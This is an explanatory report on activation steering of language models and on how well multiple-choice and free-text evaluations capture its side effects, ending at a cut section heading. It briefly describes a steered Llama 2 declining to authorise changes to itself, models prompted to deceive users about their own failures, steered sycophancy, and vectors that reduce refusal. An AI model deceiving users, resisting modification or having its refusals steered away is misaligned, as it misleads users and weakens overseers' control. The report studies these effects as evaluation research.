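# How well do evaluations measure the side effects of activation steering?

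## What is activation steering, and what counts as a side effect?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it is running. The user adds a vector (a long list of numbers) to the model's activations, the intermediate results it computes between input text and output text, without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. The weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same, so the user can strengthen, reverse or switch off the change from one reply to the next. Researchers have steered models toward honesty and away from flattery, and have made them refuse more or fewer requests.

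The same vector usually changes other behavior as well. A model steered toward honesty may start to repeat itself or get more exam questions wrong. Anyone relying on a steered model needs to know how large these changes are, but the usual tests detect only some kinds of damage. The way a model produces text helps explain why the damage occurs.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

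p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the only serious candidates are "Yes", with a logit of 2, and "No", with a logit of 0. Their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. An intervention that lowers the logit of "Yes" by 2 makes the two equally likely. This can change the whole reply, because every later token depends on the ones already written.

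A language model turns text into logits through a stack of layers. It keeps a vector for each token position, which holds 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Before the first layer, this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each of that model's 32 layers computes an update, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

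Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a researcher can add a vector in the same way. A vector added after layer 13 becomes part of the input to every layer above, and those layers carry its influence to later token positions. They also combine it with whatever else is in the stream, in ways that nobody designed, so a single vector can change the logits in several ways. The simplest form of the method also adds the vector at every chosen position, whether or not the token there is related to the target behaviour.

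### Where the vector comes from

The common recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vectors from questions with two lettered answers. One such question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; answer A consents and answer B does not. They ran the model on the question twice, once with each letter appended, recorded the residual stream at one layer at the position of the letter, and subtracted one recording from the other. Averaged over N questions, this gives the steering vector:

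v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer. Both runs use the same question wording, so most of its contribution cancels. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the influence of any single question's peculiarities. The method relies on the behaviour being the only systematic difference between the two sets of answers.

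Steering then replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. In one demonstration a user tells Llama 2 that people should eat only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and α = 2, the model praised the idea. With α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet, on grounds of health.

The person applying the formula chooses the layer, the token positions, and the sign and size of α. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. They added the vector at all positions after the user's prompt. They also kept the coefficient within a narrow range, because both GPT-4 and human readers judged that larger values degraded the text. Most published figures on side effects describe a single operating point, meaning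 one choice of layer and coefficient.

### An honesty vector at work

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In each one, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gives the model a job and describes a failure by the model, such as overlooking a security hole during a code review. The prompt ends with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. The affected user then asks about the failure.

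The researchers collected the model's own honest and dishonest replies in 50 scenarios, averaged the activations over each reply, and fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to separate the two groups. They used the classifier's weights as the direction of the steering vector. This is a variation on CAA, but on this model the two methods produce nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers (1 would mean identical). The researchers scaled the vector so that a coefficient (α) of 1 shifts the activations by the average gap between honest and dishonest replies along that direction. They chose to steer at layer 26 of 80 with α = 4, a shift of four times that gap.

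They then tested the model on 112 other scenarios. An LLM judge (a language model that rates replies against a written rubric) scored each reply for honesty, using the true facts as a reference, and separately for coherence.

| Condition | Honesty (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 |
| Deceptive prompt, steering at all token positions | 75 | 89 |
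| Deceptive prompt, steering only at the reply's tokens | 38 | 91 |
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 |

The vector restored most of the honesty that the deceptive prompt had suppressed, but only when the researchers added it to the prompt's tokens as well as the reply's. They suspect that steering the prompt weakens the deceptive instruction before the reply begins. Steering also lowered coherence by five points and reduced scores on tests unrelated to deception.

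A coefficient such as α = 4 means little unless readers know how the steering vector was scaled. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, scale their vectors to length one before applying a coefficient. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports the size of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation size at that layer, so that readers can compare settings across models.

### What counts as a side effect

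A side effect is any difference between the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts, other than the change the steering was meant to cause. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) orient every measure so that higher is better, then subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score. A positive result means damage, and a negative result means improvement. Some weak interventions improved scores that the researchers had not targeted.

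Measuring a side effect requires comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts. In the table, the steered model's coherence of 89 should be compared with the 94 that the unsteered model scored under the same deceptive prompt. Comparing its honesty of 75 with the 93 under the honest prompt instead shows how much of the lost honesty the vector restored.

Evaluators also need to decide what steering is "meant to cause", preferably before they run the test. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which presents a method for steering honesty, tests the model on arbitrary preferences, such as whether it prefers blue or red, and counts any shift as an error. Someone who wanted the model to be candid about everything, including its favourite colour, could reasonably count the same shift as a success.

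Yang and colleagues sort side effects into language quality, task ability, and safety and reliability. Language quality covers whether the text is fluent, well ordered and free of excessive repetition. When Herbster and colleagues extended their honesty test to five-turn conversations, the model with the fixed vector reused more of its earlier sentences and phrases than the unsteered model did under the honest prompt. They included the unsteered model for comparison because some reuse is normal as a conversation grows.

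Task ability is how well the model solves the problems it is given. The same honesty vector lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic subjects, by about 13 points from 82.2. The exam questions don't prompt the model to lie, so greater honesty doesn't easily explain the lower score.

Safety and reliability covers changes in what users can trust the model to do or refuse, including changes in bias and truthfulness. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models to reduce hallucination (unsupported or false claims), then checked which political opinions the models would endorse. Depending on the model, agreement moved by up to 25% toward the right or 28% toward the left, which testing only for hallucination would not have revealed. They call such spillover from one safety-relevant behaviour to another "entanglement".

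Side effects of this sort are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models along roughly 50 behaviours each, and an LLM judge scored every reply on 67 behaviours, from concision to the detection of harmful intent. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant link, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, so most of the effect came from the learned directions rather than from disturbing the activations. The researchers also limited the coefficients to a range in which the text stayed coherent, so these changes occurred in replies that would look normal to a reader.

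### How researchers measure the changes

Evaluations of steering often use the same few measurements. A multiple-choice shift is how much steering changes the relative probabilities of fixed answer options. Benchmarks such as MMLU measure the share of questions the model answers correctly, and others count biased answers, false beliefs, or harmful requests the model fulfils. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. LLM judges rate replies for fluency, coherence or relevance, and simple counts detect repeated phrases. KL divergence measures how far the steered next-token probabilities are from the unsteered ones. It is the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the token's unsteered probability times the logarithm of the ratio of its unsteered to its steered probability.

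### Three ways for a score to mislead

Here, a score is valid if it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so whether a score is valid depends on the conclusion. For example, the 13-point drop on MMLU supports the claim that the steered model answers fewer exam questions correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model lost knowledge or only got worse at choosing among lettered options.

Steering can damage a model without lowering its score on a given test. Raj chose coefficients that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit of one, three or five percentage points, then used the same settings on further tests, including arithmetic word problems. Some of these settings still damaged abilities that the three benchmarks don't cover. A test can also miss a side effect if the score is already near its minimum. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*,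 steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says, and measured how often it agreed with various claims. The unsteered model accepted statements such as "the Earth is flat" less than 6% of the time. Its agreement could hardly fall further, so a test made up only of false statements would have shown no side effect. Buchan also tested the opposite statements, and agreement with the true ones, including that the Earth is round, dropped by 20%.

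A score can also change when steering has done no damage. KL divergence measures every change in the model's output probabilities, including the intended one, so a high value on the scenarios where an honesty vector is supposed to work may simply mean that it worked. Luo and colleagues avoid this by computing KL divergence on neutral prompts that do not overlap with their behavioural data. Perplexity can mislead in the same way, because steering a model away from toxic language should raise its perplexity on toxic passages.

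Side effects are hardest to spot when the score moves in the intended direction for a reason other than the one claimed. Luo and colleagues list several possible explanations for any successful result: the vector may represent the intended concept, disrupt the model broadly, reflect an artefact of how the researcher built it, or make the model generally more likely to oppose the user. Buchan's experiment gives an example of the last. Steering greatly reduced the model's agreement with users on matters of taste, as a treatment for sycophancy should, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, which means that the vector also made the model more disagreeable in general. The effect on sycophancy was still much larger. Where the model had agreed about equally often before steering, sycophantic agreement fell by 89% and agreement with facts by 14%. The result therefore supports the claim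 that the vector reduces sycophancy but contradicts the claim that it affects only sycophancy, at least in this one model.

Broken text can be misleading in a similar way. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studies dishonesty instilled by training, and scores replies by their similarity to correct and incorrect reference answers. Even gibberish gets a score, because it is closer to one reference than to the other, but that score doesn't measure what the model holds to be true.

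Because CAA builds its vectors from lettered answers, a vector can also capture the letter rather than the behaviour it stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which the letter C always stood for "expected" behaviour. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under all five new assignments, the shifts in the model's scores matched the old letters more closely than the letters' original meanings. Under the original assignment, steering towards the letter and steering towards the behaviour would produce exactly the same gain, so a test that keeps the lettering fixed cannot distinguish them.

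## Do multiple-choice shifts predict what the steered model writes?

Researchers often use questions with two lettered answers to show that a steering vector works and to check what else it changes. Most people who use a steered model, however, will read its free-form text. Tests of lettered answers and tests of free-form text agree for only some behaviours, and a large shift between lettered answers does not guarantee any change in the text.

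### Scoring an A/B item

To score one of these questions, called an A/B item, the evaluator ends the prompt at the point where the model would name a letter and reads the logits of the two letters there. The model writes nothing. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, score the item by the difference

d = z₊ − z₋

where z₊ is the logit of the letter that shows the behaviour and z₋ is the logit of the other letter. Raj instead rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one:

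p = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The multiple-choice shift is the average change in d or p between the unsteered and the steered model. Since p rises whenever d rises, both scores always change in the same direction for a single item, but the sizes of the changes can differ a good deal. If steering raises d by 1, p goes from 0.50 to 0.73 when the unsteered model favored neither answer (d = 0), but only from 0.982 to 0.993 when it already strongly favored the answer (d = 4).

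An evaluator who reports only p can miss a side effect on behaviours that the model almost always or almost never shows, even when the logits shift a good deal, as with the false statements in Buchan's experiment. Tan and colleagues prefer d for a different reason. They expect it to respond more linearly to changes in the activations. They measure the average d at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a straight line and use its slope to measure how well a vector steers.

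Both scores depend only on the tokens A and B. If steering cut their combined probability from 95% to 5% but kept their ratio the same, neither d nor p would change, even though the model would rarely answer with either letter. On the items that Tan and colleagues used, A and B consistently had the two highest logits, which justifies leaving out the other tokens. Evaluators who use large coefficients should check that this still holds.

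The same items also test for spillover. Raj steered four models along each of seven behaviours in turn and scored the other six with their own A/B items, at seven depths in each model, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The average absolute change in p was about 0.036 at the most sensitive depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the others. Spillover this small would be reassuring if the models' letter choices reliably predicted what they write.

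Evaluators often measure the intended gain with A/B items too, and they weigh the damage against that gain. A vector that lowers an exam score by two points may be worth using if it makes the model's replies more honest. But if the gain appears only in lettered answers, users would not notice any benefit to offset the lower score.

### Why researchers use the format

Tan and colleagues agree that free text is what ultimately matters, but point out that it is hard to score objectively. With an A/B item, nobody has to judge whether a reply was sycophantic. They also rely on Panickssery and colleagues' finding, from their work on CAA, that when a reply begins with A or B, the rest of it usually agrees with that letter. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model settles on a behaviour when it picks the letter.

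That finding applies only to replies that begin with an option letter. An open question has no options, so the model never reaches the step that supposedly determines its answer. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiple-choice and open-ended results generally correlated, but they did not test the link themselves, and they list the multiple-choice format as a limitation of their study.

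A comparison of methods gives more direct support. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compares four ways of computing steering vectors from the same contrasting examples, testing them on seven behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On items about corrigibility (whether the model accepts being modified), CAA's average difference gave the corrigible answer a mean probability of 86%. A classifier's weights reached 79%, and two methods based on principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, reached 64%. The paper also used GPT-4 to score free-text answers, and it reports that the average difference did best on most of its tasks, which included both formats. A/B items can therefore help to pick a method, but a ranking of methods doesn't show whether a gain of a given size on the items brings a matching gain in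 the text.

A third argument for A/B items is that they need no LLM judge, whose ratings may be biased. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, compared eight steering methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In their main test, an LLM judge scored freely written answers on whether they were both true and informative. To check the results without a judge, they paired the best correct answer to each question with the best incorrect one and counted how often the correct letter had the higher logit.

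On Llama 3.1 8B, all eight methods for steering toward truthfulness beat the unsteered model in both tests, but the methods ranked quite differently in each. The method that came first on lettered answers came fifth in free text, and the rank correlation across the eight methods is only about 0.43. The table shows three of the methods. DISCO-Q steers the model's queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. SKOP, the paper's own method, removes the parts of DISCO-Q's vector that pull attention away from important tokens.

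| Method | Truthfulness, free text | Truthfulness, lettered answers | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 72.0 | 59.6 |
| CAA | 76.8 | 81.5 | 20.3 |
| DISCO-Q | 66.1 | 84.4 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 84.2 | 55.5 |

SKOP keeps nearly all of DISCO-Q's effect in both columns, but the comparison between CAA and DISCO-Q depends on the format. In free text, CAA gains more truthfulness than DISCO-Q but loses more ability, so a user might reasonably choose either. With lettered answers, DISCO-Q is ahead on truthfulness as well as ability, and there seems to be no reason to use CAA.

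Part of this disagreement may come from the vectors rather than the test. For the lettered version, the researchers built new vectors from examples that ended in an answer letter, and they chose the steering strength separately. The ability scores come from the free-text settings and are averaged over four steering targets. The table shows that evaluation format can change which method looks better, but not how a single vector behaves in both formats.

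### An early challenge

Some researchers already suspected in 2024 that multiple-choice tests made steering look more effective than it was. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) proposed that an evaluation should use open-ended contexts that resemble the intended use, consider the model's probabilities as well as the text it generates, produce results that are comparable across behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

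They illustrated the first requirement with CAA's corrigibility vector in Llama 2 7B. They asked the steered model whether it authorised a change to make it speak more formally. When the prompt listed two lettered answers, it chose the one that authorised the change. When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

Their second example shows that a single written reply can also mislead. They steered the model toward short-sighted choices and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. It wrote that it would wait, but at the word that stated its choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a 39% probability, so sampling again could easily have produced the opposite answer. The reply alone would make it look as if the steering had failed.

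To meet their own requirements, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it. They measured the likelihood the model assigned to each continuation with and without steering, and rescaled the results so that behaviours could be compared. They then averaged the changes over the continuations where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest, because a model that already behaves as intended has little room to improve. For each vector, the method reports how much the likelihood of the matching continuations rose and how much the likelihood of the opposing ones fell.

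For the quarter of continuations with the weakest initial preference, inference-time intervention, which edits selected attention heads, raised the likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of untruthful ones by the same amount. CAA's hallucination vector, with its sign reversed, raised the likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.03 and lowered that of hallucinated ones by 0.04. The corrigibility and short-sightedness vectors did worse, because they made the opposing continuations less likely, by 0.04 and 0.05, but also made the matching ones slightly less likely. A vector that simply disturbed the model could produce the same pattern. Pres and colleagues concluded that earlier reports may have overstated the success of these methods.

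Panickssery and colleagues had suspected that the sycophancy vector might reduce truthfulness. Pres and colleagues also used their protocol to test for this side effect, and found almost no effect on truthful and hallucinated continuations, with changes of about 0.01 or less.

The test covered only one small model, with CAA at one layer and one coefficient, and GPT-4 wrote all the text. Llama 2 might never produce those continuations, and the likelihood of a finished passage doesn't show whether the steered model would repeat itself or become incoherent. The protocol is closer to real use than an A/B item, but it still doesn't examine what the steered model writes.

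### The same vectors in both formats

Gao and colleagues compared the two formats more directly. They followed the published CAA procedure for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, and tested the same vectors on A/B items and open questions in two Llama 2 chat models. They used up to 50 A/B items for each behaviour. Three LLM judges rated how strongly each of 918 free-text replies showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10, and the median rating was the reply's score. The judges agreed closely with human raters on a sample of the replies.

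The A/B column below gives the change in the log-likelihood of one letter relative to the other. For single-token answers, this equals the change in d. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Behaviour | Model | A/B shift | Change in free-text rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 [2.86, 4.84] | +2.72 [1.66, 3.82] |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 [2.26, 3.38] | +0.29 [−0.65, 1.24] |
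| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 [2.90, 4.70] | +0.10 [−0.16, 0.44] |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 [2.03, 3.56] | −0.36 [−0.96, 0.04] |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 [−1.25, −0.08] | +0.49 [−0.04, 1.13] |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 [−1.17, 0.58] | +1.74 [1.00, 2.55] |

For refusal, the multiple-choice shift of 2.80 multiplies the odds of the refusing letter by about 16, but the free-text rating changed by an average of −0.13 across the two models, which is indistinguishable from zero. Swapping the two letters hardly changed the A/B result, so a preference for one letter does not explain the difference between the formats. Someone steering a model toward harmlessness could see a large gain on refusal items and wrongly expect the model to refuse more harmful requests.

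The refusal vector may have little effect without multiple-choice options, or the unsteered models may already have refused or complied so consistently on these prompts that the ratings could not rise. One of the three judges recorded no change, which fits either explanation.

For sycophancy, the two measures disagree in the opposite direction. Averaged over the two models, the A/B score fell by 0.48 while the free-text rating rose by 1.11. A researcher who relied on the A/B items would have discarded a vector that made the 7B model's replies more sycophantic.

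The sycophancy result also matters for side effects. If sycophancy had been an off-target behaviour, an evaluator relying on the A/B items would have seen no increase and missed a rise of 1.74 points on a ten-point scale.

One weakness of the comparison is that Gao and colleagues, following the published protocol, used a coefficient of 1 for the A/B items but 2 for the open questions. This strengthens the refusal result, since refusal did not increase in the text even at twice the coefficient. For sycophancy, however, the larger coefficient may have produced the effect, rather than the format. The two models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Hallucination clearly rose in free text only in the 13B model, and sycophancy only in the 7B model, although the A/B shifts for each behaviour were similar in the two.

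### Replies that never end

Raj tested the same three behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. He kept the layer and coefficient he had already chosen for each vector based on its gain on A/B items, within a limit on lost exam accuracy. Each model answered 24 open prompts per behaviour, once steered against the behaviour, once unsteered and once steered toward it. An LLM judge rated every reply from 0 to 4 without being told which condition it came from.

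| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering moved sycophancy as intended in both directions, and more strongly on prompts about language research than on political ones. Steering against refusal reduced it, but steering toward refusal did not increase it, although an average of 2.62 out of 4 seems to leave room for an increase. Hallucination ratings rose slightly whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. With only 24 prompts per model and a judge that nobody had checked against human raters, a rise of 0.22 is weak evidence that steering in either direction causes hallucination, but better evidence that the vector gave no useful control over hallucination in free text.

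The settings had looked reliable on A/B items. Across all 109 interventions that Raj selected, gains on new A/B items closely tracked gains on the items used for selection, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The hallucination vectors also worked on TruthfulQA questions that Raj had not used to build or tune them, where seven of eight combinations of model and direction shifted answers as intended, but these questions also had two fixed answers. The vectors worked on new two-option questions but failed on free-text prompts, which suggests that the change in format caused the failure. However, the free-text prompts also differed in content, which may explain part of it.

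The judged scores also leave out a serious kind of damage, because they exclude replies that did not end. Some replies reached the limit of 2,056 tokens, so Raj generated them again with a limit of 4,096. In 12 of the 288 sets of three replies, at least one reply still did not end. He removed all 12 sets so that every remaining steered reply had an unsteered one for comparison.

Twelve sets are only 4% of the total, but they all came from Llama 3.1 in two conditions. When Raj steered that model against refusal, 7 of 24 prompts (29%) produced a reply that never ended. When he steered it toward hallucination, 5 of 24 (21%) did. A user would notice this at once. The ratings miss these failures because they cover only the prompts on which all three replies ended. A/B items miss them too, because the evaluator reads the logits at one position and the model writes no reply. Raj reports the failures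 separately from the average scores.

In both studies, steering toward refusal did not increase refusal in free text, and sycophancy vectors could change what a model wrote. The studies are not fully independent, because both include Llama 2 7B and use the CAA datasets. Neither tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so the gap between multiple-choice and free-text results could be larger or smaller in the models most people use.

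### When lettered answers are enough

Some steered models are used only to choose among fixed options, such as sorting customer complaints into categories or picking the better of two drafts. For these uses, a multiple-choice test measures the behaviour directly, provided the evaluator varies which letter stands for which answer.

The multiple-choice format also suits large searches. Raj could scan every layer of four models because each A/B item takes a single pass through the model, whereas a free-text test requires generating hundreds of tokens and a judge to read them. Im and Li's results suggest that such a search will often find the better method. It will also reject some vectors that would have worked in text, as the sycophancy result in Llama 2 7B shows, so a researcher who cares about a particular behaviour should try a few of the rejected vectors on open prompts before discarding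 them.

Lettered answers cannot show how much a steered model's writing will change. No study here offers a way to convert a shift in logits into a change in text, and the refusal results suggest that no single conversion would work for every behaviour. An average shift is also a poor guide to individual prompts. Tan and colleagues found that for several of their 40 datasets, steering moved nearly half of the items in the wrong direction, even within the multiple-choice format.

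For side effects, a positive result on A/B items is more useful than a negative one. If steering toward honesty shifts the model's answers on refusal items, the evaluator has good reason to check how the model handles real requests. The evaluator still has to check when the answers don't shift, because the model's free-text replies may have changed anyway. Ong and colleagues' audit rated free-text replies on 67 behaviours, which shows that researchers can check them on a large scale.

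A free-text test should use the same layer and coefficient as the A/B test, because otherwise a difference between their results could reflect stronger steering in one of them. The evaluator should also count the replies that never end before removing any.

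## What does a shift between lettered answers measure?

Steering can shift a lettered answer by changing the model's preference for either the judgement or the letter that stands for it. When Gao and colleagues changed what the letters meant but kept the same steering vectors, most of the shifts followed the letters rather than their meanings, though not in every model or on every task.

### One vector, three predictions

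The main test uses NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Gao and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify such cases by answering A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. They paired cases with the same setting and behaviour but different labels, and built CAA vectors from the activations at the last token before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This gave each model three vectors: from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected, and from normal to expected.

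Under the original lettering, the vector from taboo to expected should raise C relative to A, whatever it has captured. Now suppose the prompt uses X for expected, Y for taboo and Z for normal, and lists the options in the order Z, X, Y. The possible explanations then make different predictions:

| If the vector captured | It should raise | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| the meaning (expected over taboo) | X | Y |
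| the symbol's index (third in its set over first) | Z | X |
| the displayed row (third line over first line) | Y | Z |

To measure this, let Δs(o) be the change that steering causes in the log-probability of answer symbol o. Each vector has a target label, which it is meant to favour, and a source label, which it is meant to move away from. Then:

semantic-label effect = Δs(symbol that now means the target) − Δs(symbol that now means the source)

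extraction-index effect = Δs(symbol at the target's original index) − Δs(symbol at the source's original index)

The extraction-index advantage is the extraction-index effect minus the semantic-label effect, where "extraction" means building the vector. It is positive when the old symbols account for more of the shift than the current meanings do.

### What happened when the letters changed meaning

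The table averages the results over the four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Index effect | Label effect | Index advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 0.00 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | 4.04 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
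| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 3.17 |

In the original test, steering multiplied the odds of the target letter against the source letter by about 100, a score of 4.63. Most of this shift stayed with the old letters after the letters changed meaning, so the score seems to overstate how strongly steering controls the model's judgement. Under two of the new letterings, steering toward a label made the model less likely to choose it.

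The vectors probably captured some meaning as well as letters. Suppose a vector captured only letters, raising one, lowering another by the same amount and leaving the third unchanged. The average label effect would be zero in the last three rows, where two letters swap meanings, and minus half the index effect in the two rows where every letter changes meaning. The observed label effects are all at or above those values. By the same arithmetic, a vector that captured only meaning would give index effects of zero or less, rather than effects near 3.

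In this test each letter always appeared in the same row, so the effect could have come from the row instead of the letter. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues tested every combination of six ways to assign meanings to the symbols, three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and six row orders, for 108 conditions.

| Model | Label effect | Index effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
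| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The index effect is larger than the row effect in every model, and larger than the label effect in every model except Qwen. The index effect still exceeded the label effect on the 309 pairs that the unsteered models classified correctly under all six letterings, so confusion about the new answer keys does not explain this.

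"Index" is a loose name for this effect, because most of it depends on the letters themselves. In Mistral, the effect was 4.68 with A/B/C but only 0.32 with 1/2/3, and it weakened in the other models as well. Gao and colleagues don't claim that the models represent an abstract "third option".

### Where the letter effect comes from

To find which part of each vector produced its index effect, Gao and colleagues calculated which changes to the activations would most quickly raise one letter's logit relative to another's. Across many prompts, these changes lay mostly within a space of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, while the activations themselves have thousands. They then split each vector into the parts inside and outside this space. The part inside had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of its index effect, while the part outside produced 1.0%.

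Most of a vector can therefore be unrelated to the answer letters, even when the vector shifts lettered answers almost entirely by acting on those letters. Removing the letter-sensitive part revealed no hidden effect on meaning, since the remainder's label effect was even smaller than the whole vector's.

Where in the prompt the researchers recorded the activations mattered as much. When they recorded at the end of the scenario, before the question and the answer options, the index effect fell by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004 on a scale of probabilities. Rescaling the new vector to the original's length did not restore the effect. This fits the idea that the original vector had captured the model's preparation to write a particular letter. But the label effect was also close to zero, so recording earlier did not produce a vector that acted on the meaning of the answers.

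Which effect is larger also depends on depth. Halfway through the layers, with vectors of equal length, the label effect was larger than the index effect. At three quarters of the depth, the index effect was larger in all four models, including Qwen, although Qwen's results had favoured meaning in the test that also varied symbols and rows.

### When the meaning wins

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the label effect averaged over the same four models was positive and larger than the index effect under all five new letterings. The difference from NormBank may be due to the task or to the layer, because three of the four models were steered at layers closer to the middle. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen again favoured meaning and the other three favoured the old letters.

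The published CAA vectors for hallucination and refusal also pass a simple version of the test. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the vectors' effects were between 0.94 and 1.10 times their original size. Researchers who use CAA often randomise which letter stands for the behaviour while building the vector, which removes the most obvious way for the vector to encode a preference for one letter.

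Balancing the letters helped on NormBank as well. Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six letterings and rescaled the result to the original length. Under the original lettering, this balanced vector had a gain of only 1.26, compared with 4.62 for the ordinary vector. But when the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the balanced vector had the larger gain, 3.91 compared with 2.85. Someone who tested only the original letters would have chosen the vector with less effect on the answers in words.

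Balancing the letters does not fully remove their effect. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters in all their datasets, but their vectors still worked better when the desired answer was A, or B, depending on the dataset. The favoured letter was B for corrigibility and A for questions about whether the model knows it is a language model.

Gao and colleagues conclude that a gain under one assignment of letters to answers does not by itself identify what a vector controls. They do not claim that steering only ever changes which letter the model favors, and their results would contradict that.

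### Other answers that move for the wrong reason

Two further studies found effects that depended on the form of the answer. In one test in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), researchers copied a model's full activation vector from one multiple-choice prompt into another, to make it pick the option in the same position. This worked on 75.3% of pairs when both prompts used letters, but on 7.3% when the second prompt used digits. In 44% of those cases, the model wrote the first prompt's letter, which was not among the options.

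The label can also be a whole word. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that answered "entailment" to every logic question, even when the right answer was "contradiction". A steering vector appeared to fix this completely when applied only to the questions the model had been getting wrong. When they applied it to questions the model already answered well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the vector pushed the model toward "contradiction" regardless of the logic. Simply raising that word's logit had much the same effect on other reasoning tests.

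Yuan and Vlachos point out that tests on unrelated subjects would miss this, because their answers don't use the word "contradiction". But almost every multiple-choice benchmark uses A and B, so a preference for a letter can affect answers on tests that have nothing to do with the steering.

A vector can also act on the content of the options, rather than their letters, without representing the intended concept. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, used a vector meant to steer a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model toward correct answers on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, correct or not. Reassigning letters would not expose this problem, because the model's preference is for the answer's content. An evaluator would have to separate the questions where the unsteered model preferred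 the correct answer from those where it preferred the wrong one.

### What this could do to a side-effect score

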